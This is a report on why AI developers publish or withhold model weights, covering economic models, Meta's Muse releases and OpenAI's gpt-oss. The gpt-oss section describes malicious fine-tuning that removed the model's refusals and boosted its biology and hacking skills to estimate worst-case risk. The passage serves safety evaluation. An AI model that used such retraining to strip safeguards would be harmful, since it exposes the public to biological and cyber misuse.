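K_A is the computing that the company's own producers put into the model, and K_−A is what everyone else puts in. The Greek letters are the rates at which each improves quality. The company chooses between licence fees now and a model that improves faster, which raises the profits of the producers it owns.

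Habibi proves that if opening a model and keeping it closed are worth the same to a company at some quality, the company opens models below that quality and keeps better ones closed. This threshold depends on the company's lead over the best open model. In the simulations it rose as open models improved, so a company could open ever better models as long as its lead stayed within roughly the same percentage. Medium-sized companies are the most likely to open their models. A small company has few products that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to keep its model closed and collect fees. A very large one gains little from outside help because it does so much of the work itself.

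Habibi checked the prediction about leads on 86 real models, scored on a general-knowledge test with a 100-point scale. For every 10 points by which a new model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release its weights. The model's own score made almost no difference once Habibi accounted for the lead. This suggests that companies kept models closed because they were ahead of the competition, not because they were powerful. But the study dates from January 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview, so none of those developers had to decide whether to release a model that good at hacking.

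The prediction about leads still fits the record, since the best models are closed and near-frontier open ones come from companies that are behind. The prediction about size fits badly because Mistral and Moonshot are start-ups with few products of their own, which by Habibi's reasoning should keep their models closed. The mismatch probably arises because the only competitor in the mathematical model is free and inferior, so a small company can always sell access. A real start-up also competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and may have hardly any API revenue to give up. Habibi leaves competition between developers for later work. The mathematical model also assumes that published weights improve automatically as other people use them. In practice, users put their improvements into separate copies, and the developer has to find and adopt them.

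Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, consider a developer that expects a cheap rival. In the first of two periods, the developer sets a fee and a level of openness, η, which can range from good documentation to downloadable weights. A business customer then adapts the model for its own product. In the second period a rival offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the customer stays or leaves. Experience with the old model is a reason to stay. But the more the first developer has published, the easier it is to switch, because the customer can reuse the public tools and configurations with the rival's model. The customer stays if

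k × Q ≥ η

where Q is the amount of work it put into the first model and k measures how much that experience saves it later.

The developer then has three sensible strategies. It can open the model fully, charge a high fee and accept losing the customer ("Harvest"). It can charge the high fee but restrict openness just enough to keep the customer ("Defend"). Or it can charge a low fee, so that the customer uses the model more and learns it better, which lets the developer be somewhat more open without losing the customer ("Dominate"). The table shows the profits for one set of Xu and colleagues' illustrative values, with fees of 2 or 0.8, a maximum openness of 0.55 and k = 0.03.

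| Strategy | First fee | Openness | Profit, period 1 | Profit, period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2 | 0.55 | 24.8 | 0 | 24.8 |
| Defend | 2 | 0.32 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 36.1 |
| Dominate | 0.8 | 0.38 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 25.9 |

Here the developer does best by holding back, only to keep a customer. With different values and a weaker learning effect, Harvest is the best strategy, so a company that expects to lose its customers anyway may choose full openness.

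The main weakness is the assumption that only the developer sells access to its model. With public weights and a permissive licence, other hosts would undercut the high fee, so Harvest would be less profitable than the analysis suggests. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two developers' models are equally capable, so their results apply better to closely matched competitors than to a company with a long lead. Neither economic model includes a cost to the developer if someone uses its AI model to do harm.

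### A worked example

Adding that cost takes only arithmetic. A company should release its weights if

A + C > R + H

A is the value of adoption, meaning users, talent and other people's improvements. C is the gain to the company's other products. R is the API revenue the company loses. H is the expected cost of harm or penalties, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by what the company would pay for it. The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars over one year.

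| | Small follower | Leader | Chip seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, adoption | 80 | 500 | 50 |
| C, other products | 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| API revenue | 60 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of it lost on release | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| R, revenue lost | 30 | 4,000 | 50 |
| H, expected cost of harm | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 1% × 50,000 = 500 | 1% × 50,000 = 500 |
| A + C − R − H | +60 | −3,000 | +1,500 |

The follower and the chip seller release their weights, and the leader doesn't. With everything else unchanged, the leader would release only if its API revenue were below $2.5 billion. Strictly, R should be lost profit, because the company no longer pays to serve the customers who leave. If computing costs half of revenue, the leader's loss falls to $2 billion, but releasing still leaves it $1 billion worse off.

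Now suppose that each new generation of models doubles A and C, triples API revenue and makes an incident five times as likely.

| A + C − R − H | Small follower | Leader | Chip seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | +60 | −3,000 | +1,500 |
| Generation 2 | +60 | −11,500 | +1,450 |
| Generation 3 | −120 | −42,500 | −4,750 |
| Generation 3 if H were zero | +130 | −30,000 | +7,750 |

All four terms grow with capability, and the result depends on which grows fastest. Lost revenue alone is enough to keep the leader from releasing weights, both now and later. The other two companies stop only in the third generation, when the chance of an incident is 25 percent, and they would keep releasing if the cost of harm were left out.

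H includes only what the company pays, which can be far less than the damage. A follower worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion, even if the harm to society is a hundred times larger, so it has less reason to hold back than a rich company with the same model. H may also shrink once someone else has released an equally dangerous model, because another one adds little risk. Growing capabilities will therefore stop followers from releasing only if the law or their own conscience makes them consider the harm to society.

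### What Western developers have done

Nvidia sells chips, so it has no obvious commercial reason to stop releasing open weights as long as more model users means more chip sales. RedMonk names Nvidia's Nemotron, along with Inkling from the American start-up Thinking Machines, as rare exceptions to Chinese dominance among the largest and best open-weight models of 2026. The company has put 19 models under OpenMDW, a licence written for AI models rather than ordinary software.

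IBM's Granite models have at most 30 billion parameters, and IBM designed them for particular business tasks on customers' own machines. IBM could keep releasing them indefinitely without affecting how close open weights are to the frontier.

Google is both a leader and a seller of complements, and it handles the conflict by selling access to Gemini and releasing the weights of the smaller Gemma. Habibi found the same split in data from early 2024, so it isn't a response to the dangers of recent models. The split suits Google because a small open model attracts developers without replacing the product that earns the money.

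Mistral has the hardest choice because it has no chip, cloud or advertising business to pay for its models. It released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to Mistral AI's announcement. It opened an API preview of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month and published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Under the new licence, anyone may retrain the model and use it commercially, but a company offering it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. This addresses the weakness in Xu and colleagues' argument, since other hosts can no longer legally undercut Mistral without paying it. In the worked example, the new licence lowers R and leaves most of A intact.

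Mistral also admits that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier. It says the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests in its own tests, and Mistral gives a specialised version only to selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense. The company claims the top score among Western open-weight models on a widely used index, behind the Chinese models. It raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, so its investors evidently don't think that publishing weights ruins the business, though they may be counting on the new licence.

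American developers already tend to use restrictive licences. The Manhattan Institute found that, among open releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of Chinese models had a permissive licence (Apache 2.0 or MIT), compared with 29 percent of American ones.

Thinking Machines and Reflection AI are American start-ups that depend on investors. Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning open models, which Inkling complements. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open models near the frontier, and will have to earn that money back from something other than the weights. RedMonk expects investors to increasingly question how open-weight start-ups will make money. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes its training data and code along with its weights. It has almost no API revenue to protect, so releasing weights is nearly always worthwhile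 for it, and the limit is how large a model it can afford to train.

### How much is open, and how late

RedMonk's figure of 51 percent open overstates how healthy open release is near the frontier, because a small Granite model counts the same as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. American open models are mostly small enough to run on local hardware, while Chinese ones usually have 70 billion parameters or more. An American company could therefore publish as many models as ever while its open releases fell further behind the frontier.

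RedMonk also finds that weights are arriving later, and Meta is its clearest example. Meta published the weights of some early Llama models on the day it announced them, took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1, and later withheld Behemoth. It also announced a newer version of Muse Glimmer before the first version's weights were out. RedMonk attributes most of the early delays to safety reviews. It gives examples rather than a full dataset, so the trend is plausible but not firmly established.

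The arithmetic supports RedMonk's suspicion that the motive is now mostly commercial. If a model earns its API revenue evenly over a year, Mistral's 23-day wait saves about 6 percent of the revenue it would lose by releasing the weights immediately, and a 100-day wait saves 27 percent. The real savings are probably larger, because a model earns most when it is new. But waiting also reduces the value of adoption. Chinese companies usually publish within two weeks, so a model that is available only through an API for 100 days may no longer be the best free one when its weights come out, and the developers it was supposed to attract will already be building on something else.

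## Why did Meta stop releasing the weights of its strongest models?

Meta published the weights of its main language models until 2025, then kept the next one, Muse Spark, closed. Since August 2026 it has been publishing weights again, but not those of its best model. The three common explanations for the change are fear of misuse, the wish for revenue, and the poor reception of Llama 4. The wish for revenue fits the dates best. Llama 4's poor reception helps explain why Meta rethought its policy when it did, and fear of misuse may account for part of the delay.

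### From Llama to Muse Spark

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest case for open release in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed versions of Unix. He argued that businesses want to retrain models on their own data without depending on one supplier. Meta also worried about depending on another company, because Apple's rules had long limited what it could build for phones. He thought secrecy would do little to stop China, since spies can steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. He also wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving Llama away wouldn't reduce its revenue.

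Zuckerberg never promised to release every model. On a podcast that year, he said a significant change in AI capabilities might make it unsafe to open-source a model (Fortune, 2025). In February 2025, Meta also adopted a Frontier AI Framework, which ruled out releasing any model the company judged too risky.

In April 2025 Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it was still training. Users complained of mixed quality and bugs, and Meta never released Behemoth. Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI work around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its head, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta through a $14 billion deal with Scale AI, the data company he had founded. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that members of the new group had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model instead.

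On 30 July Zuckerberg published a second letter, about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human ability and helps each person pursue their own goals. He wanted to share its benefits widely, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". SiliconANGLE (2025) read this as a pullback from Meta's position a year earlier. Meta committed itself to very little, though, because a company can be careful and still release nearly everything.

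Muse Spark, which Meta launched as a closed model on 8 April 2026, was the company's first model since hiring Alexandr Wang (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to offer versions of its new models under an open licence eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure that the open versions added no new levels of safety risk. That plan combines a staged release with an altered model, so "stopped" never quite described Meta's policy.

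| Date | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published them at launch |
| Previewed April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Never published them |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept them |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept them |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Kept them for 71 days, then published them on 15 October |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published them at launch |
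| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Kept them |

### How far below its best Meta set the open models

Muse Glimmer, Meta's distilled model, has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Five days before releasing Glimmer, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, which has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many. That ratio exaggerates the difference in ability, because Spark uses only 42 billion parameters at a time and a distilled model keeps much of its parent's ability. Meta called Glimmer one of the best models of its size, comparing it with other small models, not with its own flagship.

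Meta's flagship, Muse Spark 1.1, also trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one coding leaderboard in July (Fortune, 2026). Glimmer was therefore a reduced copy of a model family that was not at the frontier.

Meta's October release was far more substantial, offering the full 816-billion-parameter model for download (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), this is the model Meta launched in August. People can run it at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory.

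But Meta had replaced it at the top of its range three days earlier. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes the two new models as its most capable to date, and both are closed. Zuckerberg called Wonder "a much larger and more advanced class of models", according to NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). By his description, the weights Meta published in October belonged to a lower class of model than Wonder.

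Meta's claim to the best American open-weight model may not have lasted long either. By December, Amazon's Ergo led the American open models in Raschka's count, and it was barely near-frontier. By his method, a model that scores lower than Ergo can't have a shorter lag, so Muse Spark Open, if his index covers it, was barely near-frontier at best by then.

### Did Meta think its models were too dangerous to publish?

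Wang has given the most direct safety explanation. According to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, he told Bloomberg that Meta's earlier approach to open source no longer suited its most advanced models, and that Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary because of elevated risks flagged in early training, including biological ones. The article is a short second-hand summary, and a flag in early training is weaker than a finding that the finished model crossed a threshold. Still, his account fits with what Axios heard in April about checking the open versions for new risks.

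The timing fits poorly with the safety explanation. When Zuckerberg wrote his cautious letter in July 2025, Meta's best published models were the disappointing Llama 4 pair, so he was at most anticipating a danger. In August 2026, only four months after keeping Muse Spark closed, he promised to release the weights of Spark 1.2, a later model from the same family. For safety to explain both decisions, the later model would have to be safer to release than the original.

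Meta's October announcement gives a partial answer. Muse Spark Open went through additional safety training because it was an open release, and Meta reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. The extra training is a weak reason for confidence because anyone with the weights may be able to undo it. PyTorch's announcement the same day covered tools for fine-tuning the model, which honest developers need but people with worse intentions could also use. Meta may also have learned from fuller tests that the early warnings overstated the risk.

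Marginal risk could also be part of the answer. By October, Chinese developers had already published Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so a Meta model of similar ability would have added less danger than in April. That would be a reasonable argument, but Meta didn't make it in the announcement.

Zuckerberg's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, is hard to reconcile with Wang's explanation. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'*, he argued that restricting AI to prevent its misuse for cyberattacks and bioweapons pushes the world towards centralised power. He would rather regulate the physical production of harmful materials. He also proposed that AI companies share partly trained models with the government, so that officials could protect critical infrastructure without delaying public release.

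The two positions aren't strictly contradictory. Zuckerberg wants many people to *use* powerful AI, and Meta can arrange that by selling or giving away access without letting anyone download the weights. He made this fairly plain in a September interview covered in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, where he criticized companies that train more advanced models and don't release them at all. He said of Meta, "It's not that everything we do is open source either." A closed model that anyone can subscribe to meets the standard he set in that interview, but it wouldn't have met the standard of his 2024 letter, in which he wanted developers to hold and change the model themselves.

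Meta had set its conditions for withholding a model well before Muse Spark, so it could have announced that the model met one of them, but it appears never to have done so. Wang's remark about elevated risks came closest, but he didn't name a threshold. In October, by contrast, Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had passed the tests that its current policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, requires before release. Meta published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report later.

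Meta says Muse Wonder has the company's strongest safeguards so far against cyber misuse and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those safeguards are easier to enforce on a closed model, so safety could justify keeping this one closed even if it didn't justify keeping Muse Spark closed. But Zuckerberg told the Financial Times in the week of the launch that AI can be "engineered with normal guardrails", which he probably wouldn't have said if he believed his newest model was too dangerous to release openly.

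### Did Meta want to earn money from them?

The 2024 letter relied on the claim that Meta didn't sell access to models, but by October 2026 Meta did. Developers could buy Muse Wonder through an API, subscribers to Meta's coding tool could use the stronger Wonder Full, and Meta planned to add Wonder to the paid version of Muse, its personal assistant. Prices ran up to $200 a month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. The API revenue Meta would lose by publishing the weights (R in the worked example) was close to zero for Llama but substantial for Muse.

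Meta's costs were also growing. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* reported that Meta's capital spending budget for 2026 was $145 billion, mostly for data centres. In May the company had cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, partly to offset spending on infrastructure. Meta's shares rose by as much as 4.7 percent after the Wonder launch, which suggests that investors liked the idea of paid models.

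Subscriptions alone won't cover such costs soon. A million people paying the top price would bring in $2.4 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the capital budget. Meta wouldn't lose many subscribers by publishing the weights, since few people want to run a very large model on their own hardware and most would rather use a finished assistant. The bigger threat is that hosting companies could use the weights to undercut Meta's API.

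The licence for Muse Spark Open addresses that threat. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Small firms, researchers and hobbyists can use the model freely, and the licence lets developers distil smaller models from it. Llama's licence was already restrictive, but it required special permission only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which hardly any hosting company has. Seven hosts offered Muse Spark Open on the first day, presumably with Meta's agreement where they needed it.

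The license's limit on hosts protects sales but does nothing about bioweapons, since terrorists are unlikely to comply with a license. The terms are therefore better evidence of Meta's motives than its general statements about openness. The timing also suggests a commercial motive, because Meta withheld the weights of Spark 1.2 while it was the company's leading model and published them three days after a better model went on sale.

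The main problem with the revenue explanation is that Muse Spark had almost no revenue to lose in April 2026, when it ran mostly inside Meta's own apps, with a limited private API. If money was the reason, Meta must have been planning for future revenue. That's plausible, since Muse Spark 1.1 and a public API followed within three months, but it is an inference. Meta's executives seem not to have given revenue as the reason for closing the model, and they had little incentive to say so when safety sounded better.

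Meta had a different commercial motive for publishing Glimmer. Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, argues in *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) that open models let Meta reach people on hardware it doesn't control. Meta makes almost no phones or personal computers, but a free model can run on those made by other companies. Glimmer suits this purpose, and Meta loses few sales by giving it away because it is much weaker than the paid models.

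### Was Llama 4 the reason?

Zuckerberg said in the September interview that he had wrongly assumed scaling up language models would resemble Meta's other machine learning work. When Meta launched Llama 4, he said, "we were off the trajectory that we needed to be on."

Zuckerberg's August essay comes closest to an official explanation for the gap in open releases. "Now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running," he wrote, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon," according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. On this account, Meta never turned against open weights but had nothing worth publishing while it rebuilt its team. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) instead treated the return to open models as another restart of a struggling strategy.

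The explanation that Meta was rebuilding fits Behemoth well and also fits the months between July 2025 and April 2026, when the new lab had no finished model. It doesn't explain why Meta kept Muse Spark's weights closed, since that model was finished and good enough to launch.

Disappointment alone should arguably have pushed Meta toward open release, since trailing companies have the most to gain from it and Wang admitted that Muse Spark trailed its rivals on coding. But Habibi found that what mattered was a developer's lead over the best open model, and Muse Spark may have had such a lead in April. Kimi K3, which appeared in July, would have narrowed it. That would explain why Meta became more open in August, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

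Llama 4's poor reception probably mattered more through its consequences. It led Zuckerberg to bring in, at great expense, Wang and new researchers who had no particular attachment to Llama's tradition of open weights. It also left Meta with a much larger investment to recover. If Llama 4 had succeeded, Meta might have kept publishing its best weights for another generation, but the rising cost of training and the prospect of selling an assistant to billions of users would still have pushed it towards closed models.

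### What Meta has promised

Zuckerberg's promises in August were modest. Meta would release "some" open models and publish the weights of "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta published those weights a little more than nine weeks later. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review each release against them. Directors with that power could in principle block a dangerous release, or keep a chief executive from using safety as an excuse for a commercial decision. But Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the shareholder votes, so he can largely choose the directors.

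He also wrote that foreign developers have an advantage in open models because American ones must comply with many more restrictions on training data. WDEZ quotes his conclusion that US policy "must reduce this additional friction" if American open models are to lead, and reports that he wanted the government to rethink the rules on distillation. Meta had signed the industry letter against restrictions on open-weight models in July, according to The Indian Express, so he was extending an argument that much of the industry already shared.

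He may well be right about American competitiveness, but his complaint can't explain why Meta stopped releasing the weights of its strongest models. Limits on training data make every American model harder to build, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Looser rules would probably help Meta build better models, but it could still keep the best ones closed.

Zuckerberg also warned that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. Meta took 71 days to publish the weights of Spark 1.2. He could fairly reply that customers had access to the model throughout, but that would again show that he no longer necessarily means weights when he says "release."

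In its October announcement, Meta repeated that it intends to use open weights to help spread the benefits of superintelligence. It seems to have made no promise to release Muse Wonder's weights, although it promised to release Spark 1.2's within five days of that model's launch. If Meta followed the same schedule for Wonder as for Spark 1.2, it would release the weights 71 days after launch, on 22 December 2026. The launch of Wonder's successor is probably a better predictor than that schedule, because Meta released Spark 1.2's weights only once it had a stronger model to sell.

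## What did OpenAI's gpt-oss release show?

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In the years between, it had sold access to closed models. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model for harmful tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and it published the results. Its reasoning justified this release but would probably rule out releasing a near-frontier model's weights today, and OpenAI seems not to have attempted that since.

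### How good the models were

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion at a time, and it runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes. Both handle only text. OpenAI released them with a usage policy under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence Mistral chose for Large 3. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $4 million, a small fraction of what a state-of-the-art model costs.

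OpenAI mostly compared the models with its own closed ones. On reasoning tests, gpt-oss-120b beat o3-mini and came close to o4-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI had launched in April. The Decoder reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 2622 on competitive programming problems, against 2719 for o4-mini, and fixed 62 percent of a set of real software bugs, against 69 percent. On a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3 percent, o4-mini 85.2 percent and the larger o3 88.8 percent. The open models also made up facts more often, which is normal for models of their size.

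Measured against o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b was a little under four months behind, so it was near-frontier at release. OpenAI launched the much stronger GPT-5 the same month.

How gpt-oss compares with other open models is less clear. OpenAI claimed that the two models beat open models of similar size on reasoning, a comparison that excludes much larger Chinese models. The tests that included the strongest open models of the time, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, were about biology, and no open model consistently did best on them.

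### Why OpenAI published them, and why it waited

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced plans to release an open-weight model in March 2025. In June he moved the release to later in the summer because the researchers had found something unexpected that needed more time. In July he postponed it again, without giving a new date, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

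Earlier that year, Altman had said OpenAI was on the "wrong side of history" on open models. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) presents the release as an attempt to correct that while keeping the company's most valuable technology closed.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives several other reasons for the release. It says that free models help poorer countries and small organisations, and that some customers want to run AI on their own machines. OpenAI had also avoided training the models to make their written reasoning look good, so that researchers could study it for signs of misbehaviour. The announcement adds that capable open models "created in the US" help expand "democratic AI rails". It doesn't mention China, but the strongest open models that summer were Chinese, so this fairly clearly implies that OpenAI didn't want to leave open models to Chinese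 developers.

The release did OpenAI little commercial harm. Developers who wanted image input or built-in tools still had to use the API, as OpenAI noted in its announcement, and GPT-5 gave paying customers a reason to stay. A year later, Meta similarly published Muse Spark 1.2 only after Muse Wonder had gone on sale.

### Retraining the model to do harm

In a test called malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that others could do with its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model extensively but not build one like it from scratch.

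Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and it kept its general ability, so OpenAI could not count on refusals to stop a capable attacker. They then made two more versions, one trained on biology tasks using a web browser and the other on hacking puzzles from security contests. OpenAI kept both versions private.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 and the three Chinese open models. It didn't retrain the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added.

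The four main biology tests gave mixed results.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Knowledge of the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Retrained gpt-oss beat the experts; the released version scored about 0% because it refused |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% | All models beat the experts |
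| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | All models fell short |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | All models fell short |

Retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss instead of a near-final one, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. The models knew a great deal about biology but were much worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, a skill that a novice would probably need.

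OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without those cuts. So these mild changes to the training data didn't noticeably weaken the model, though stricter filtering might.

The hacking results were much weaker. On professional-level puzzles, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 and only slightly above ordinary gpt-oss, a difference that could be chance. In five simulated networks, where a model had to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without help. The specialised training added little because most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

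### How OpenAI decided, and what reviewers changed

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on two findings. First, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or cyber even after the retraining. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Second, OpenAI found that the release wouldn't significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because at least one existing open model nearly matched the retrained gpt-oss on most tests.

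The second finding depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the tests, and OpenAI found in follow-up comparisons that they had caught up. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a month or two earlier, it would have had a harder time arguing that the model added little.

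Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. OpenAI added training data on debugging lab procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions come from procedures that aren't online. It also fixed ProtocolQA, because an earlier version had overstated the models' abilities.

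METR (2025) published its own account, under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review the text. It had made 17 of the recommendations and counted five of its six urgent ones as done. The exception was its request for clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it judges this holistically, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how the published study differed from an earlier draft on this point. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

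This matters because gpt-oss was compared with o3, which was already close to the High threshold. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI rejected a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, arguing that it caught something the other tests missed. o3 also fell short of the experts on the new test, which supports OpenAI's argument. Still, the "below High" rating rested mostly on one kind of skill, and outsiders can't check where the threshold was.

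The review was narrow in other ways. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what would happen if someone with more money than the attacker it had imagined improved the model. For example, a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss for legitimate reasons and publish the result, giving everyone else a better starting point.

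### What happens when the best models are over the line

OpenAI never wrote its rule as a formula, and Wallace and colleagues describe the decision as a holistic one. But it roughly amounts to two conditions. Let W be a model's score on a dangerous ability after malicious fine-tuning, T the threshold, and O the score of the best open model already available. OpenAI can release the weights if

W < T and W − O is small.

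The scores below are invented, with the threshold at 100.

| Model | W | O | Below the threshold? | Adds little? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to gpt-oss in August 2025 | 80 | 79 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well ahead of other open models | 95 | 80 | Yes | No | No |
| As dangerous as an existing open model | 120 | 120 | No | Yes | No |

A company that looked only at what its release added would publish the model in the last row, but OpenAI would not if it keeps to both conditions. Wallace and colleagues explain that the comparison isn't enough because a series of releases, each slightly better than the best open model, could reach the High or Critical level without any one of them standing out. In the invented numbers, four releases that each add 5 points would take open models from 80 to 100.

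OpenAI's best models had already crossed its High threshold in biology when it published gpt-oss. In July 2025 it had treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product that can browse and use software, as High. It kept that model behind its own safeguards and published a weaker one, which is the "smaller models only" policy. Because the threshold stays fixed while the frontier advances, a developer that always stays below it has to publish models that are further and further behind its best.

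Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as weights that resist harmful retraining. They gave no date, but OpenAI released an open model with abilities similar to o4-mini's a little under four months after o4-mini. At that pace, it could have had an open equivalent of ChatGPT agent by about November 2025. It would probably have taken longer, because ChatGPT agent was a larger system with more tools, but the estimate suggests that the rule might have allowed only one or two more generations.

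The study's hacking results are less reassuring than they seem. If weak general ability held gpt-oss back, then every general improvement makes a model better at hacking, with or without malicious fine-tuning. In the 2025 study, no model could complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided. A year later, GLM-5.2 got as far through AISI's 32-step corporate attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the 2025 result went out of date quickly.

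### What OpenAI has done since

After gpt-oss, OpenAI's main open release was gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, the same two models retrained to sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI seems to have published no general-purpose successor by December 2026. The newest entries on its *Research* page, from 22 September to 4 November 2026, include GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and an image generator, but no open-weight model.

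gpt-oss-120b roughly matched OpenAI's o4-mini, which was about 20 months old by December 2026. By that measure, gpt-oss was more than three times as far behind the frontier as Amazon Ergo, which was barely near-frontier itself, although the estimates for the two models come from different tests.

To repeat its 2025 release, OpenAI would have to publish the weights of a model close to its cheaper current ones. It advertises GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's API price. Since OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level for cyber, which is above High, a model with Sol's abilities would very probably fail the first condition. It would also compete directly with Sol for customers who want a cheaper model. OpenAI therefore has both safety and revenue reasons to keep such a model closed, and it doesn't appear to have said which matters more.

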